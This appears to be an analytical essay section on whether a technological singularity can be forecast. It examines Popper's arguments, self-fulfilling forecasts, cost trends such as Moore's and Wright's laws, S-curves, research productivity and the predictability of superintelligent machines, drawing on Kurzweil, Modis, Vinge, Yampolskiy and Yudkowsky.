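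This limit also shows a gap between Popper's premises and his conclusion, because an unpredictable influence doesn't always make the result unpredictable. Nobody can say what medical researchers will discover by 2046, but demographers can estimate fairly well how many forty-year-olds a country will have that year, because those people are already alive. New medicine, a war or a wave of migration could change the number, though probably not by half. The forecast is reliable to the extent that no plausible discovery would change the result much.

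Popper's conclusion also can't be completely general. His argument that nobody can foresee history depends on the assumption that knowledge will keep growing and will keep affecting what people do. That assumption is itself a forecast about history, though a very general one. Anyone who accepts his argument therefore has to accept that people can know some broad things about the future.

### Detailed and bare singularity forecasts

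Singularity forecasts vary greatly in how much detail they give. The claim that machines will one day outthink people resembles the prediction of television. I. J. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine in 1965 by what it could do, and left its design to others. Kurzweil's prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test is of the same kind, since the test involves a conversation and doesn't specify how the machine works. Neither of Popper's arguments rules out claims like these.

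Kurzweil's account of learning, warfare and eating in the 2040s is much more open to error. Scriven observed that the more information a forecast contains, the less confident we can be in it. If a contrary person has a hundred options, an observer can safely predict that she will pick one of them, and fairly safely that she won't pick number 37, but can't predict which one she will pick. The same trade-off applies to descriptions of the future for a simpler reason. If a description contains ten independent details and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰). The chance is higher if the details depend on one another, but then a single error can undermine several of them. For example, if people never accept devices that connect their brains to computers, several of Kurzweil's chapters become irrelevant.

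Kurzweil's details also had to use concepts available in 2005, such as nanobots, which engineers had already imagined. If progress is as fast as he expects, people in 2045 will live with inventions that nobody had a word for in 2005, and a description that leaves them out may mislead even if every item in it comes true. Faster growth of knowledge makes this problem worse, so forecasters who expect rapid discovery should be especially cautious about details. Kurzweil's admission in 2024 that nobody can confidently describe life after the singularity fits his theory better than his earlier chapters do.

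A bare forecast becomes vulnerable again once it has a date. The ordinary way to predict when engineers will finish a machine is to list the remaining problems and estimate how long each will take. But listing them all requires knowing how to build the machine, and a forecaster who knows that has nearly invented it. The people who first predicted television had no such list. Kurzweil avoids this difficulty by extending a curve, so his dates depend on whether discoveries can come at a regular pace even when their content can't be foreseen. Popper's arguments don't settle that question because they concern what people will discover.

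### When a forecast changes the result

McDonough argues that publishing Marx's forecast of revolution helped to defeat it, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of their system and correct them. McDonough goes too far in saying that publication ensured the failure, since strikes and elections also pushed employers toward reform. Publishing a forecast can also push events toward it. Lenin used Marx's work to help bring about a revolution in Russia, where Marx's theory gave the least reason to expect one.

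A public forecast can be correct even when it affects the outcome it predicts. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani proved this under fairly general conditions in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election polls in the same year.

An invented wheat market shows how their result works. If farmers expect a high price, they plant more wheat, which lowers the price. Suppose the price in dollars is 9 minus half the price farmers expected. Without any announcement, they expect last year's price of $4, so the price will be $7. An official who works this out and announces $7 will be wrong, because farmers who believe her will plant more and drive the price down to $5.50. But if she announces $6, the price will be $6. The last column shows what happens if farmers only half believe her and expect a price midway between $4 and her figure.

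| Announced price | Result if farmers believe it | Result if they half believe it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| $7.00 | $5.50 | $6.25 |
| $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.50 |
| $6.40 | $5.80 | $6.40 |

In general, let P be the announced value and R(P) the result that follows. A correct public forecast is a value P* for which R(P*) = P*. Suppose P and R(P) both lie between the same lowest and highest values, and a small change in the announcement never makes the result jump. The result is at least as high as the announcement at the bottom of the range and at most as high at the top, so the two must be equal for some announcement in the range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this conclusion to forecasts of several quantities at once.

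The theorem does not apply to the green and red box because the box has only two settings, with nothing in between. Scriven thought a contrary person could defeat statistical forecasts as well. If someone predicts that she will choose from the first half of a list r percent of the time, she can do so 100 − r percent of the time. But this fails when r is 50, because she then does exactly what was predicted. To defeat every forecast, she would need a response that jumps, such as never choosing from the first half when the forecast is 50 percent or more and always doing so when it is less.

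Policy can contain jumps of this kind. A government might stop a dangerous project if the published risk of disaster is 10 percent or more. Suppose the actual risk is 30 percent if the project continues and 1 percent if it stops. Any published figure of 10 percent or more would then lead to a risk of 1 percent, and any lower figure would lead to a risk of 30 percent, so no single published figure can be correct. An adviser can still say "30 percent if you continue, 1 percent if you stop", which is the kind of conditional prediction Popper allowed.

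Even where a correct announcement exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how much people will believe her. In the wheat market, the correct forecast is $6 or $6.40 depending only on how much people trust it. J. S. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied economies with uncertain futures and found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves.

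*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a machine-learning paper, is more optimistic still. It claims that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect them. The paper uses a statistical standard of accuracy, under which forecasts pass if, roughly, the real outcomes could be random draws from the forecaster's probabilities. Over many cases this is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose the adviser in the previous example has 29 similar projects to assess. She could publish a figure just under 10 percent for nine of them, which would then have a 30 percent risk, and exactly 10 percent for the other twenty, which would have a 1 percent risk. The average risk would be (9 × 30 + 20 × 1) ÷ 29 = 10 percent, as published, although every single figure would be badly wrong. This standard suits loans or hospital admissions,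 which come in thousands, but is little help with a singularity, which would happen once.

### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the best-known case of a technological forecast that people then worked to fulfil. Making a new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software, mostly from different companies. These suppliers have to be ready at the same time, because a company loses its customers if it is late and has nobody to sell to if it is early. From the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry published roadmaps of what the next generation would need and when, and an international version followed. Gordon Moore came to describe his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

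This only partly weakens the law as evidence for a natural tendency in technology. On Kurzweil's figures, the computing power a dollar bought was already doubling every two or three years before Moore published his forecast in 1965, so the forecast can't have caused that earlier growth. The faster doubling afterwards might come from the target, from the feedback between better computers and better design, or from both, and the price data aren't enough to tell which. A target also can't make the physics easier. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the interval between generations had stretched to about two and a half years, although the whole industry still wanted two.

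If the target explains part of the trend, extending the curve is a conditional prediction. It will hold as long as companies keep believing in it, coordinating and finding the money.

### Does belief in inevitable AI drive the race to build it?

Some critics suspect that singularity forecasts work the same way. A company that thinks its rivals are bound to build a superhuman machine has a reason to build one first, however dangerous it considers the project. Vinge relied on this kind of rivalry when he argued that the singularity would come.

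Palacio-Vera's model helps show when the suspicion would be correct. He distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors who join a run on a bank are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible beforehand, because the announcement determines what people will do.

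Suppose that ten companies could build a superhuman machine, and that each will try only if it expects at least five of the others to try. If a trusted forecaster announces either that all ten will try or that none will, her forecast comes true because the companies believe it. Now suppose that four of the companies will try whatever the others do. The other six will still hold back if they expect only those four to try, so their decision still depends on the forecast. If a fifth company is also committed, the remaining five will join whatever anyone forecasts, because each already has five rivals.

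Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the real one. The companies also expect large profits and might race without any theory of the singularity. Forecasts can also work against the race, since a government that believes them may restrict the technology, much as capitalists who read Marx could reform their factories. But the critics' explanation is incompatible with the claim that the machine is inevitable. If companies build it only because they believe the forecast, they would not have built it had they believed something else.

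## Whether overall trends can be predicted when single events cannot

Kurzweil agrees that nobody can foresee individual inventions. In an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*, he said that nobody could tell whether Google's stock would be higher or lower in three years, but that he could give an accurate figure for the price of computing in 2010. He thinks the irregularities of single events average out in the overall trend. If he is right, Popper's argument that discoveries are unforeseeable does not undermine his dates. The evidence supports him on the prices of many products over a decade or two. It is much weaker for forecasts forty years ahead, and it is of little use for predicting how people will live.

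### Inventions and gas molecules

Kurzweil (2006) compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but trillions of trillions of molecules together obey the laws of thermodynamics very precisely. Technology, he writes, likewise consists of a vast number of unpredictable projects, "all of which give rise to a predictable outcome".

A total can be predictable even when the individual contributions to it are not. Suppose that each research project contributes one unit of progress on average, give or take one unit. If the projects are independent, the typical error in the total, relative to its size, is 1/√n, or 10 percent for 100 projects and 1 percent for 10,000. For the 10²⁵ molecules in an office, it is less than a trillionth. This works only if no single contribution dominates the total, the contributions are nearly independent, and the surrounding conditions stay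 the same.

Even a slight dependence between projects spoils the result. If any two projects have a correlation of ρ, the typical error becomes

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.01 between projects, the error for 10,000 projects is 10 percent instead of 1 percent, and a million projects would hardly improve on that. Real projects depend on one another much more than that, because they compete for the same funds, are hit by the same recessions and use the same equipment. Some contributions, such as the integrated circuit, are also enormous.

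Kurzweil's own theory weakens the comparison between technological progress and a gas. If progress feeds on itself, as Kurzweil believes, a lucky breakthrough speeds up later progress, whereas a fast molecule soon loses its extra speed in collisions. Feedback might still produce a regular trend, but for a different reason than the one that makes gas pressure regular.

A gas also stops obeying the gas law when it gets cold enough to turn into a liquid. Sornette and Osorio make a similar point about statistical forecasts, which can be close to the best possible as long as the regime doesn't change. Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, and so can say when it will fail, but nobody has derived a rate of technological progress from the behaviour of inventors. As with the simplified cellular automata, some totals follow a simple rule and others don't, and the only way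 to find out which do is to look at the data.

### What the costs of dozens of technologies show

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected between 10 and 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer. They fitted six formulas to the data up to a past date and compared each formula's forecast with what happened next. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did nearly as well as the best of them.

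This supports Kurzweil on an important point, because steady exponential improvement is common outside computing, even though computers improve unusually fast. Nagy and colleagues also cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, as Kurzweil says.

The forecast errors grow quickly with time, however. They used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from rooftop solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five. If the error kept growing in the same way, it would reach about a factor of twenty by 2040.

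Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain this growth with a simple model:

log(cost next year) = log(cost this year) + trend + shock

Each year's shock, good or bad, permanently changes the starting point for the next year. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data, the expected squared error after τ years is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The term τ comes from the accumulating shocks, and τ²/m comes from a small mistake in the estimated trend, which the forecaster repeats every year. With five years of data, the sum is 1.2 after one year, 30 after ten and 100 after twenty.

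They tested the model with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years, the errors grew about as predicted. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Other tests have found errors in the opposite direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies in which every method underestimated how fast costs would fall. It also describes a successful test of Moore's law, in which a trend fitted to transistor counts up to 2014 gave a range that contained all the counts up to 2018.

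Forecasters can also use the model to estimate how accurately they could predict when a technology will reach a given price. The table applies the full version of the formula to transistors, whose cost fell by about 39 percent a year, and to solar panels, whose cost fell by about 10 percent. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the errors shown. The errors in years are how much earlier or later than predicted the technology is likely to reach the price.

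| Years ahead | Transistor price | Transistor date | Solar panel price | Solar panel date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Factor of 3 | 2 years | Factor of 2 | 7 years |
| 20 | Factor of 6 | 4 years | Factor of 3 | 12 years |
| 40 | Factor of 20 | 6 years | Factor of 7 | 19 years |

Transistor prices are harder to predict than solar panel prices, but the date when they will reach a given level is easier to predict. This is because transistor prices change faster, so an error in the predicted price shifts the date less. For the same reason, Kurzweil's date hardly depends on his estimate of the brain's computing power. If the model held for forty years, a forecast with a margin of 12 years either way would be right about 95 percent of the time. That is a respectable result for Kurzweil's method, but the model assumes that the underlying trend never changes, and it was tested only on forecasts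 up to twenty years ahead.

### Which technologies the data leave out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had shown no significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. Their results therefore concern technologies that improved, and a forecaster can't always tell in advance which ones those will be. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without any long-term trend. Nuclear electricity and solar panels both appeared in the 1950s. Nuclear electricity then became two or three times as expensive, while a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, after adjusting for inflation.

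Some technologies probably never entered the data. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, which an invention that failed in its third year would not have.

The successful trends are also less smooth than Kurzweil suggests. The cost of reading DNA is one of the things he says he can forecast, and it has the fastest average improvement in the data. But in a typical year, it departs from its trend by almost as much as the trend itself, so the cost might fall by 80 percent in a good year and hardly at all in a bad one.

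The cause of these trends is also uncertain. Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, did best in the 2013 tests. Under it, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If production grows exponentially, Wright's law and Moore's law describe the same curve. For solar panels, production doubled about every three years while cost fell by about 10 percent a year, so cost fell by about 26 percent with each doubling.

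If solar factories made the same number of panels every year, under Moore's law the price would keep falling by 10 percent a year. Under Wright's law, the next fall of 26 percent would take just over four years, the one after that nearly nine, and the one after that about seventeen. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, with Wright's only slightly more accurate. So we can't tell from past prices whether progress comes with time or with people's decisions to build and buy more. If Wright's law is right, Kurzweil's curve is partly a forecast of how much people will build and buy.

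### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

A curve can fit centuries of data and still be a bad guide to the next few decades. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal Science. They had fitted estimates of world population over two thousand years with the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

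As the date approaches 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, the divisor shrinks to zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. That day would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. He and his colleagues reasoned that because people cooperate, a larger population is better at overcoming natural limits and so grows faster per person. Their equation is essentially the runaway equation that Kurzweil considered for knowledge and rejected.

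| Year | Population according to the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

After twenty years the forecast looked too low, and after forty it was still only about 12 percent too high. It then failed completely. For 2020 the formula required the population to grow by more than 14 percent a year, which is biologically impossible because even the highest national birth rates are far lower. Actual growth had peaked at just over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and fallen to about 1 percent. About 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted date.

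Births come close to meeting the conditions for averaging, because they are numerous and no single one noticeably affects the total. But the decisions behind them were not independent. As incomes, education and access to contraception improved, couples in one country after another chose to have fewer children. Averaging removes the differences between families but not a change that affects most of them in the same direction.

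Henry Adams's 1909 extrapolation had much weaker foundations. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, he supposed that the length of each phase of human thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous one. He dated the start of the mechanical phase to 1600. If it ended in 1900, after 300 years, the next phase would last about 17 years and the one after that about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the later phases would take 20 and 4.5 years, and thought would reach its limit in 2025, the outer date that Fisher and Severini report.

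The rule fails because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Four hundred years is 4,800 months, and the square root of that is about 69 months, or less than six years. Repeating the calculation in months moves the limit of human thought from 2025 to 2006. Von Foerster's formula at least fit estimates covering two thousand years.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Von Foerster and his colleagues could not have seen the slowdown in their data because it had not begun. The same problem arises with S-curves. In the simplest kind, the logistic curve, growth is proportional both to the amount already achieved and to the amount still to come. If M is the ceiling, t₀ the time at which growth is half complete and a the steepness, the level at time t is

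X = M ÷ (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and initially double every year. One grows exponentially, and the other two follow S-curves with very different ceilings.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 100,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
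| 14 | 16,384 | 14,078 | 942 |

Someone with six years of slightly inaccurate data could not tell the three curves apart. Eight years later, the largest is 17 times the smallest. In general, when an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). The exponential is 1 percent higher when the S-curve is at 1 percent of its ceiling, 15 percent higher when it is at 13 percent, and twice as high when it is at the halfway point.

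Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, considers a 15 percent gap between an exponential and an S-curve large enough for anyone to notice. When the gap reaches that size, a quantity that began by doubling every year is less than three years from half its ceiling. His example is cumulative US oil production. An exponential fits the figures from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, although growth was slowing noticeably by the end of that period.

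The ceiling on a trend can also move. Annual American oil production peaked in 1970 and declined for decades, but shale drilling lifted it above the old record in 2018. Early data on an S-curve do not show where growth will level off, and even after it does, a second S-curve may follow.

### Modis, Kurzweil and the height of the ceiling

Modis and Kurzweil agree that every exponential trend eventually levels off, but they disagree about when. Modis argues that a growing process has little effect on society until it reaches roughly 10 percent of its ceiling. Computing already has a large effect, so he infers that it has only about a seven- to fourteenfold increase left. Kurzweil puts the ceiling beyond 2045 and argues that new S-curves will replace the old ones. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve, as happened when the Italian railways expanded in three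 waves.

Modis's reply shows that Kurzweil's chain need not continue forever, but not where it ends. To establish that, Modis needs the 10 percent rule. There is little reason to accept this rule, because computers were already changing offices and factories in 1980, and computing has become far more than ten times cheaper since then.

Modis's own forecasts have done poorly when they assumed that growth would soon reach a ceiling. In 2005 he put the ceiling for internet use at 72 percent of the population in the United States, about 67 percent in the European Union and 33 percent in the rest of the world. More than 90 percent of Americans and Europeans now use the internet, and so do most people elsewhere. He did allow for another wave of growth after a decade or so, but he treated the first ceiling as a natural limit when it seems to have been a pause.

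He made a similar mistake about chips. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors per microprocessor to increase less than eightfold before growth ended. The Intel chip he used as his latest example had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021, about 18 times as many. He also treated XP as the longest-lived version of Windows and the midpoint of its development. Windows 10 later went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

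Modis and Kurzweil have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same history of the universe. Modis collected lists of turning points from the Big Bang to the internet and grouped them into 28 milestones, which Kurzweil used for several charts in his 2005 book. Modis assumed that the milestones were equally important and measured the change each one brought by how soon the next one followed. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reports that an exponential and an S-curve fit these measurements about equally well. The exponential implied five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, followed almost immediately by infinite change. The S-curve puts the next two in 2033 and 2078.

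Infinite change has not arrived, so the exponential version is wrong. But Kurzweil did not calculate 2045 from these milestones, and their failure does not refute his price curve. Modis's claim that no new milestone has appeared since the 1990s is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends on what counts as a milestone. Someone else might include the smartphone or the language models of the 2020s.

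The data are poor, as Modis admits. He supplied the dates for one list himself, made up another from his own guesses and took a third from a biology professor's class assignment. He also notes that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which could make milestones crowd together near the present even if nothing had sped up.

The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that Kurzweil's reasoning leads to an absurdity. Kurzweil says that twenty years at the pace of the year 2000 would produce as much progress as the whole twentieth century. With acceleration, the same amount would take 14 years, and the same amount again would take seven. Bess keeps halving these intervals until, after about 27 years, a century's worth of progress fits into eight hours.

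Exponential growth doesn't imply this. If the pace of progress doubles every ten years, successive instalments of progress take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. The second interval is about half the first, but the third is about two-thirds of the second, and each later interval shrinks by a smaller proportion. After 27 years, a century's worth of progress would take about three years at the current pace, which is startling but not absurd. Bess's stronger argument is that physical processes exhaust their fuel or disrupt themselves, as when a nuclear explosion blows its own uranium apart.

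### Does each advance take more research?

A trend can stay regular while the effort needed to sustain it grows. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from spending. The density of transistors on chips had grown by about 35 percent a year since the early 1970s, but sustaining that rate in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had therefore fallen by nearly 7 percent a year.

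They found a similar pattern in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole. Research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

If the number of chip researchers stopped growing and their productivity kept falling at the same rate, the pace of improvement would halve about every ten years. A doubling time of two years would become four years after one decade and eight after two decades. Forecasters can't see this risk in price data. Kurzweil assumes in his model that better computers make research more productive. They may well, but over these four decades other difficulties outweighed any benefit.

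Later economists have questioned how to measure the decline. Thomas Philippon, in *Additive Growth* (2022), argues that productivity tends to rise by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If output per worker rises from 100 to 101 in one year and from 200 to 201 in a later year, the gain is the same but the growth rate has halved. This explains only a small part of the decline across the whole economy, however. If yearly gains stayed constant while research effort rose 23-fold, the gain per researcher still fell by a factor of 23. The choice of measure matters much more for chips, because each researcher now adds far more transistors than in 1971. But Kurzweil's forecast depends on doublings, so percentages are the right measure for testing it.

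Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues offer a different kind of reply in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They followed American companies for 46 years and found that patents per researcher rose, the link between patents and a company's growth stayed fairly stable, and growth unrelated to patents declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since companies sometimes file them mainly to deter lawsuits. Still, the result suggests slow growth doesn't always mean inventors are running out of ideas.

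A defender of the singularity can accept all of Bloom and his colleagues' figures and still argue that the trend might continue or even speed up. If machines can do research, the supply of researchers can grow much faster than the human population, as I. J. Good expected. But this argument relies on a claim about what machines will be able to do rather than on extrapolation, and the regularity of past prices is no evidence for that claim.

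### A price is not yet a society

Tracking component prices is often a better way to foresee new products than guessing which technologies will succeed. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's Technology Review did poorly at naming breakthrough technologies, and suggests paying more attention to components that improve rapidly, such as chips. Kurzweil gives similar advice. Someone who knows what memory and processors will cost can estimate when a pocket computer will become affordable, but not what its owners will do with it or whether they will be glad to have it.

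The laws of cost have produced similar forecasts for single products, but their forecasts for whole economies are less consistent. *Technological knowledge progress* applied them to 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017. One law implied that progress would double in about five years, while another implied that slow learning would delay the doubling by 18 years.

Social decisions can also change the price trend itself. Farmer and Lafond note that the cost of making power stations cleaner and safer has affected the price of electricity from coal and nuclear plants. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

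*Don’t Feel Bad If You Can’t Predict the Future*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes an older attempt to predict how people would live from what was known about technology. For the Chicago exhibition, 74 prominent Americans wrote in 1892 about the world a hundred years later. They knew that railways, telephones and electricity were spreading fast. They expected people to travel mainly by rail and pneumatic tube, governments to shrink and commerce to end war. None of them foresaw motorways, broadcasting or the computer. The article attributes such failures largely to human decisions, since communities can adopt a technology, resist it or use it for something its makers never intended.

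Some individual decisions average out, but others don't. If one family decides against buying a computer, another will probably buy two. Bess recalls how close John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev came to nuclear war in October 1962. If either had chosen differently, billions of ordinary decisions elsewhere would not have offset it. A forecaster could have learned nothing about the danger from the price of transistors in 1961.

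## Whether the results of a superior intelligence can be predicted

If machines far more intelligent than any person make choices as momentous as Kennedy's and Khrushchev's, forecasters will have to predict what those machines will do. The machines' individual steps would almost by definition be hard to foresee. Their results might be easier to foresee than a person's, but only for someone who knows what the machines are trying to achieve and that nothing will stop them. A machine's skill at solving problems doesn't determine its goals. So step 3 of the argument from computability, the claim that the solutions lead to one outcome, fails even if machines solve every problem.

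### Vinge's opaque wall

In his 1993 essay for NASA, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". He argued mainly from the history of life. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, because they have to try things out in the world, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Vinge expected that machines running such mental trials at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

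Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. Nobody could keep up with it, but a person with enough time could follow any one of its thoughts. A strongly superhuman mind would be different in kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He also expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves. Human ideas of good and evil might no longer apply, because they assume separate minds. He reported that science fiction writers who tried to imagine such a world felt "an opaque wall across the future".

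Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated on an email list whether people facing a superior intelligence would be like animals facing people. Hal Finney, a programmer, argued that even insects predict people in the few ways that matter to them. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people trying to catch them, and fleas and cockroaches thrive among people without understanding anything. He suggested that people might likewise predict some simple things about minds far beyond their own. Vinge had also compared people facing such minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. People can, he argued, so they can grasp the general nature of many minds more capable than theirs.

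Finney's insects, however, evolved their responses over a very long time. Butterflies that didn't flee left fewer descendants, but no instinct prepares a cockroach for a new insecticide. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History*, Wolfram (2023) similarly argues that people and their ancestors evolved alongside nature for billions of years and acquired senses and habits that pick out its predictable features. They have had no such preparation for AI, so he expects them to find it less predictable than nature.

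### Can anyone foresee every decision of a smarter machine?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn this intuition into a proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues as follows:

1. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
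4. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
5. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

He thinks this holds even if the person knows the machine's ultimate goal.

The proof reaches a contradiction only by assuming that a person can predict every decision, so it shows only that anyone who tries will get at least one wrong. It doesn't rule out predicting 999 decisions out of 1,000. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than chance, and suggests as a rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. But the amount of surprise also depends on the task. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses would choose much the same moves as a clever child, because the best moves are easy to find.

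Step 4 is false if the person gets the answers from a source other than their own reasoning. A student who has seen the answer sheet can answer every question acceptably without knowing the subject. If a machine honestly published its plans, anyone who read them could predict its actions. An engineer could predict them too, by running a copy of the program with the same inputs on a faster computer. Step 4 also ignores time. If a machine decides in January what it will do in June, a much slower mind has five months to work out the decision. So the argument applies to people who have to predict by their own reasoning, at the machine's speed.

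With those restrictions, the conclusion is true but ordinary. A patient can't foresee every decision a surgeon will make, and an amateur can't foresee every move of a grandmaster. The proof doesn't support Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. If engineers have programmed the rules of chess correctly, we can be sure that a chess program's next move will be legal without knowing which move it will be. Similarly, engineers might be able to exclude certain dangerous actions without being able to predict which of the remaining actions an AI will take.

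### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't predict its individual moves, only that it would try to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for the singularity in the 1998 debate and later worked on AI safety, explains in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) how such a forecast can be informative. He can't distinguish Kasparov from a lesser grandmaster by guessing their moves, because he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction that their game will probably end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

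The gap between the two kinds of prediction can be enormous. Suppose a spectator can guess a strong player's next move half the time. The chance of guessing forty moves in a row is then ½⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But the spectator can still forecast the result from the players' ratings. Under the usual formula, a player whose rating is d points higher has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

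where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, a lead of 400 points gives 91 percent and a lead of 800 gives 99 percent.

In Yudkowsky's other example, he is in an unfamiliar city and a friend drives him to the airport. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, or even knowing where in the city they started. In a chaotic process, by contrast, a tiny error about the starting state eventually ruins the forecast.

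A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objected that this is nothing special, since nobody can predict one coin toss but anyone can predict that about half of a large number will come up heads. Unlike the coins, however, the driver compensates for interference. If the police close a street, the driver takes another one and still reaches the airport. If someone glues ten coins out of a hundred heads up, the expected number of heads rises from 50 to 55, because the other ninety coins don't compensate.

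To this extent, a better problem-solver does make the future more predictable. A better driver can get the passenger to the flight on time even when more streets are closed. Yampolskiy quotes a passage describing the same trade-off for sufficiently intelligent programs, in which people become less confident of the program's exact actions but "more confident of the final outcome".

### What the chess example takes for granted

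The forecast about the airport depends on knowing that the friend wants his passenger to catch the flight, plans well and knows the city. Such knowledge is easy to get in chess, because the rules define winning and thousands of earlier games show who is stronger.

Yampolskiy writes that the developers of human-level AI are "in exactly the same situation" as the developers of chess programs. But he also says that people may know the goal of such a system only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Two people can agree on that goal and still disagree about policies on taxes or schools. Engineers may also be wrong about the goal they have given a machine. Wolfram points out that a machine trained on examples has to extrapolate from them in ways that people can't predict, so even developers who know which examples they used would not know exactly what the machine would pursue in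 a new situation.

The machine's advantage is just as uncertain. The rating formula depends only on the difference between the players' ratings. If both players gain a thousand points, the winner is as hard to predict as before, and the moves are probably harder to predict. The same would be true of rival governments with equally capable machines and opposed goals. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that an unpredictable environment might also limit a machine's advantage over nature. Frequent small corrections help, as they do in controlling chaotic systems, but they can't achieve a goal that events have made impossible, such as driving to an airport cut off by a flood.

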